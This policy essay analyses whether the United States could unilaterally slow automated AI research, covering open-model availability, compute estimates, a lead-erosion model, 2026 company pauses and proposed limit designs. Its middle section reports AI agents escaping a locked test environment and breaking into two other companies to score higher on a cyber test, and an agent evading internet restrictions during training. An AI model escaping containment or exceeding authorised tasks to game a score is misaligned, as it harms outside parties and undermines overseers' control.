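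The provision was simpler than Part 768 because nobody would have had to file a claim or wait months for an assessment. The control would have loosened automatically as better open models were published. The provision also did not consider where those models came from, since published weights are available to everyone. An American company could therefore have loosened the control on its own closed models by publishing a strong open one. An excellent closed model from a Chinese company would not have changed the threshold, even though the Chinese government would have had access to a comparable product.

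The rule's wording was seriously ambiguous about how many operations it takes to produce a given capability. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's closed Grok 4 scores 147.4 and used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its explanation of the rule that closed models less powerful than the best open one would need no licence. If the rule had still been in force when Kimi K2.5 appeared, that reading would have exempted Grok 4. But if the operations "needed" meant the number Moonshot had used, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ and Grok 4 would still have needed a licence.

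Reliance on widely used benchmarks was another weakness. If open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones, officials would have overestimated them and raised the threshold too far. Officials setting a limit on automated research could avoid both problems by comparing systems directly on research tasks that developers had not seen, but this would be slower and more expensive.

The provision was never tested in practice. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

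### Whether foreign developers have enough computing power

Part 768's quantity criterion is based on military need, which is a poor standard for research that developers mostly do for commercial reasons. A better standard is whether foreign developers have enough computing power to do the research that the limit would stop in the United States.

Running the agents is fairly cheap. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for six days. At that rate, 1,000 agents working all year would cost about $180 million, and the agents in the study used less than half of their allowance. Open-weight models can cost even less. AISI estimated that a long cyber run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. Any large Chinese technology company could afford 1,000 agents. A chip shortage might stop it from running as many as it could pay for,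 but it could easily run that number.

An AI agent can test a small idea on a few chips, but finding out whether an idea improves the most advanced models may take a large cluster. In early 2025, the United States had a clear advantage in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. The ratio is rough because the list covered only 10–20% of the world total and Chinese companies disclose little about their systems. It also predates the large American construction projects of 2026 and the approval of H200 sales to China.

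The 2025 rule also limited how much computing power approved companies could install in most countries outside the allied group, which gives another way to judge sufficiency. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits at what it thought would be about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. It measured computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H200 does 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it counts as 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units. The limits then convert as follows.

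| Period | Limit (millions of units) | Equivalent in H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

In the dispute over Nvidia's sales to China, Huawei was estimated to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 158,000 H200s. If one developer had received all of them, it could have built a cluster that BIS expected to be a year behind American laboratories in the first quarter of 2026 and more than a year behind in the second. But Huawei's customers shared the chips and used many of them to serve their own users. Huawei has presumably made more since then. BIS also made its forecasts in January 2025, and American laboratories may have built faster than it expected.

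Imported chips could change the result quickly. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be nearly twice the 2027 limit. The computing power available to Chinese developers therefore depends on Beijing's import policy, American rules for selling and renting out chips, and what Huawei can make.

Current evidence suggests that foreign developers have enough computing power to automate research engineering on a substantial scale, but not enough to replace the research that American laboratories could do with the largest clusters. Confidence in the first conclusion is fairly high because agents cost little to run, but confidence in the second is only moderate because the best figures are more than a year old. Huawei's production in 2026, the release of the chips in Hong Kong or a reliable count of Chinese clusters could change the second conclusion. So could evidence that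 small experiments predict the results of large ones well, because having fewer chips would then be much less of a disadvantage.

Research engineering with models as good as those American laboratories had in early 2026 would probably meet all four criteria for foreign availability, so a limit that covered it would mostly restrict Americans. Research with the best American systems and the largest clusters would not meet the quality criterion, and probably not the quantity criterion either. The finding for these systems would be out of date within months, because foreign models are improving quickly and the supply of chips could change even faster.

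## What a limit in one country would cost and whether it would last

If the United States limited automated AI research, it would first lose its lead in AI. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how quickly that would happen.

### How quickly the lead would go

Suppose that one country is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival. It limits its own research and slows to a fraction *s* of its former pace, while the rival carries on at that former pace. The leader then loses 1 − *s* months of its lead every month, and the lead is gone after

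*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

*s* depends on how much automation had sped up the research. If AI had doubled the pace, giving it up would mean *s* = 0.5, and a four-month lead would last eight months. If AI had made research only 1.25 times as fast, *s* would be 0.8 and the same lead would last 20 months.

The rival may also have been learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods or distilling its models. A slower leader then gives the rival less to learn from. If the rival slows by a share *d* of the leader's slowdown, the lead lasts

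*L* ÷ [(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)] months.

| What the leader gives up | *s* | *L* = 4, *d* = 0 | *L* = 4, *d* = 0.5 | *L* = 8, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.25-fold speed-up | 0.8 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| A twofold speed-up | 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| All new research | 0 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The total delay a leader can gain this way does not depend on *s*. When the lead runs out, the leader is *L* ÷ (1 − *d*) months behind where it would have been without the limit. With a four-month lead and *d* = 0.5, the delay is eight months, which the leader can take as a complete halt or spread over 40 months of mild slowdown.

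The model assumes that the rival advances as fast as the leader did before the limit. That fits the recent past, because open-weight models have stayed three or four months behind the best closed ones since 2023. The assumption may overstate the rival's pace if Chinese developers run short of chips.

The value of *d* is much less certain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months, taking a year to close it implies *d* = 0.5. *America First*, an essay on Substack, goes further and suggests that slowing American models alone might slow the whole world, though it describes this as speculation. It calls for a measure of how much each foreign release owes to American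 models, which nobody seems to have published.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project's estimates. The rival starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If it lost all of that help at once, the formula above would give the leader about 32 months before the rival caught up. In Gan's model, the rival catches a halted leader in 12 months, because it can still copy the leader's existing work, the help fades only as the gap closes, and its own research speeds up. The 12 months is an input to the model, so it does not confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate. The model is more useful for showing why *d* should not be treated as fixed.

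### How much speed automation adds

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. Both statements can be true if the acceleration is less than twofold or too recent to count as sustained.

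In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measured capability by Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. They assumed, from past growth rates, that algorithmic efficiency, meaning getting the same result from less computation, rises in proportion to research effort. Past data suggest that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. So if each new point made research at least 15% more productive, each gain would raise productivity enough to produce the next.

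Their rough estimate is below that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would average only 4.4% a point over the 16 points. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return has been increasing,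 so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI assistance speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up the tasks in these surveys, so a reasonable guess seems to be that a complete ban on it would have slowed an American developer's research by a factor of 1.25 to 2 in late 2026. A narrower limit would slow research less.

A guess about how much AI speeds up research could go out of date while the limit was in force. Suppose AI makes the rival's research 1.25 times as fast for ten months and then twice as fast, while the leader works without it. If the leader starts four months ahead at the rival's initial pace, the rival has five months of unassisted work to make up. At first the rival gains a quarter of a month's work each month, or 2.5 months' work over the ten months. It then gains a full month's work each month and makes up the remaining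 2.5 months' work in another 2.5 months. The lead lasts 12.5 months, compared with 20 if the speed-up had stayed at 1.25.

### The company pauses of 2026

Some AI companies have slowed down voluntarily, but only briefly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company had evidently decided that slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage if others were close behind.

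In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a locked environment and broke into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

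OpenAI slowed down again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

So companies will pause when their own systems have just caused trouble. But two weeks is a small part of a lead of several months, so these pauses are weak evidence that a company would accept a year-long limit.

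Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled why companies do not slow down by themselves. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first brings a commercial prize, and each laboratory counts only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under the common rule that would be best for all three together. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down too, but not to the same pace.

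The figures come from a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. But the model explains why a company might sincerely ask for a law and still race until it gets one.

Financial commitments make it even harder for a company to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is in multi-year commitments, which a company needs growing revenue to meet, regardless of what its executives think about safety.

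### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow development alone. The statement is therefore good evidence of support for a joint limit, but much weaker evidence of support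 for one imposed by the United States alone.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

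Amodei accepted most of the foreign availability argument about China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant national security risk. He therefore wanted to widen the lead over the next three to five years by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft. (The US government announced its own controls on remote access in November.) He thought global agreements would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that cheating could not give one side a decisive military advantage. One possible agreement, he thought, might limit how fast AI systems improve their successors.

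Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". With a lead of 4 to 8 months and *d* = 0.5, the simple model gives a delay of 8 to 16 months, but only if the United States uses up its whole lead. A year is possible, but two years would require a much larger lead or China's cooperation.

Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

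President Trump rejected the idea. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI, as Gan notes in his paper on laboratories.

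The Chinese response was also hostile. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back. The charge is understandable, since Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chip controls would give the United States more time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to do the same.

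After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments were due to hold the next exchange by November. Governments would need contacts like these to negotiate a limit, but an incident channel does not itself slow research.

### How far the satellite comparison holds

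The legal form of a limit may affect how long it lasts as much as its cost does. The 1999 satellite rule lasted more than fifteen years for most commercial satellites, partly because only Congress could end it, although people cite it as a warning that a control imposed by one country costs too much. The Trump administration abandoned the 2025 rule on exports of AI models within months.

The satellite rule took orders away from American companies, but a limit on research might at first increase an AI company's revenue. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Companies would then use chips that had been running experiments to serve paying customers, provided there was enough demand. They would lose sales later, when a foreign model became as good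 or better. Customers could then leave quickly, since switching AI models is usually much easier than switching satellite suppliers.

Critics of a research limit would also have evidence sooner than critics of the 1999 satellite rule did. Satellites are launched long after they are ordered, so the rule's effect stayed hidden for years, but anyone can compare American and Chinese models within weeks of their release. If the American lead fell from six months to three, opponents would immediately blame the limit, whether or not it was responsible.

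Industry politics are more favourable to a research limit than they were to the satellite rule. Satellite makers and their suppliers had little to gain from the 1999 rule and opposed it together. But AI companies endanger one another by moving fast, and some of their leaders have asked for a common limit.

But that support may not last. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how readily a company can withdraw a promise when its rivals are close. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone may suit the leading company but anger its competitors. AI companies have also spent years promoting the opposite argument, and opponents of a limit could quote it against them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page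 newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The United States would have fewer countries to persuade in AI than it had with satellites. Only the United States and China have AI developers near the frontier, whereas Europe and Israel also built satellites that Chinese operators could buy. Having few suppliers also helped with the joint controls on chipmaking equipment, but those suppliers were allies. In AI, the other main supplier is China, the country Washington is worried about, as it was with etching machines. Because a published model can be copied without limit, one supplier outside an agreement is enough to defeat it.

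The largest difference is in who could be harmed. Congress meant the satellite rule to prevent harm from Chinese missiles, but automated AI research could also cause an accident in the country that does it, as the July attack by OpenAI's agents suggests. A limit in that country would reduce this danger whatever other countries did.

The benefit of a limit in one country depends on how its rival responds. Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese research each have an independent 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The combined chance is 19%. A limit that cut the American chance to 2% would reduce the total to about 12%. If Chinese developers also slowed because they had less to copy, and their chance fell to 7%, the total would be about 9%. But if they took the lead, became less careful and raised their chance to 15%, the total would be about 17%, so the limit would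 have achieved very little.

### The arguments for and against slowing alone

Supporters of an American limit can argue that the United States has some time to spare and should use it while it can. Its lead over China is worth little if nobody knows how to control the most advanced systems. American companies would keep their chips and staff during a halt, so they could speed up again if China came close. Anthropic, in a paper about how the rivalry might look in 2028, calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing the best models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A limit on research would not give up that lead.

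The AI Futures Project also argues that American companies cannot reliably protect their models from a foreign intelligence service, so if they race to build far more capable systems, China may steal those systems almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. This is a good argument only if companies use the time to improve security.

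*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether an early advantage in AI lasts. It points to the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models and to efficiency gains that let competitors catch up with far fewer resources. If the lead will disappear anyway, a government loses less by giving up some of it for safety.

Opponents reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive. If AI research starts to accelerate by itself, a country six months ahead might get much further ahead, and one that slowed down just before then might never catch up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in skill could turn into large gaps in power. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump on the importance of winning. Even Bauschard (2026), who criticises the idea of a race in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop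 while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would bring military domination.

Opponents also object that restarting may take longer than the simple model suggests, because officials have to notice that the rival is catching up, agree that it matters and change the rules. A secret Chinese project might leave them no time to do this. Gan finds that a leader that advances more slowly than its rival does through its own research will be overtaken unless it finishes first. He also finds that even a slowdown that preserves the lead gives the country less time to react later.

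Both sides' arguments depend on whether AI research is about to accelerate by itself, which is uncertain. If it is, a few months of lead could be extremely valuable, but the systems would also change faster than people could test them. If it is not, the lead and the danger both matter less. A prediction of rapid acceleration therefore strengthens both arguments without showing which is right.

Present evidence supports a short, adjustable American limit more strongly than an open-ended one. The United States could probably maintain a limit for several months without being overtaken. It could not do so for several years unless China also slowed down.

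### Designs that could survive the pressure

A limit could depend on what rivals do. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government cap the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, and then tighten the cap if China adopts similar rules or relax it if China accelerates. American companies would have much less reason to campaign for repeal, because the law would not hold them back while a competitor overtook them. China would also gain something by restraining its own developers, since American ones would slow down in response.

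The difficulty is finding out what China is doing, because laboratories can keep their best models private and American companies would have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. An independent body would therefore have to measure the gap between the two countries and publish its method.

A formal agreement with China would solve part of this problem but create another. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI models while their chip stocks keep growing. The longer the agreement lasts, the faster a country that cheated could catch up, and the less time the other would have to respond. In his main example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on values Gan assumed, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that even a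 joint limit needs regular review.

The chance of reaching an agreement also depends on what each government expects to get from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a mutual pause is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A government that keeps announcing that the winner will take everything therefore makes an agreement harder to reach.

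Congress could instead base the limit on the size of the lead. Suppose the best estimate of the lead is six months and the government wants to keep two in reserve, to allow for errors and the time it takes to restart. It can then give up four months. If the limit deprives companies of a 1.25-fold speed-up and the rival learns nothing from them (*d* = 0), the government can keep it in place for 20 months, or for eight if they lose a twofold speed-up. Assuming *d* = 0 is cautious, because any dependence on American models would make the lead last longer. The reserve has to be fairly large because estimates of the lead vary so much.

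Comparing a limit with the country's lead can also show that the rule is badly chosen. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Foreign developers can already use open-weight models that match American ones from about four to eight months earlier. Under a nine-month rule, American researchers would therefore have slightly worse tools than anyone in China could download. A period of about six months would make their tools roughly equal, and officials could change it as the gap changed.

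An expiry date would force the government to look at the evidence again. The satellite rule had none, so its critics had to make the case for change. With one, supporters of a limit would have to show that it was still worth having. Congress might set the limit to expire after 12 months and allow an extension only if the government published an estimate of the lead and explained what had been achieved in that time.

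A limit that expires has a serious drawback, because companies can prepare for its end. While it was in force, they would keep installing chips and collecting ideas. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, a company would resume at twice its old pace after a one-year halt. The government could reduce this effect by lifting the limit in stages.

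A country would lose less of its lead under a narrow limit than under a broad one, and companies would have less to complain about. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), for example, proposes safeguards that apply only when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers would have to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. These duties would slow research much less than a ban on AI assistance, though they would also gain less time.

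The nine-month rule is also usefully narrow because its effect depends on how fast AI is improving. Companies lose little by using old models if new ones are only slightly better at research. The rule slows them down a great deal only when new models are much better, which is when slowing down is most likely to be necessary. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate could therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow companies down much.

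In Gan's model, that timing is a problem if the rival keeps racing. A rule about the age of models and a cap on monthly risk both reduce the danger from American research but increase the danger worldwide, because they slow the leader most in the late stages, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up. Requirements to reserve computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk because it wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research.

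The disagreement is about whether the rival is still racing at that point and how careful it is. Gan assumes, without offering evidence, that China learns about safety half as fast as the United States from the same effort. If China were as careful as the United States, parity between them would be less dangerous. A government that expected to act alone could still reduce the risk by starting with requirements on computing power and leaving the stricter late limits until China had joined an agreement on them.
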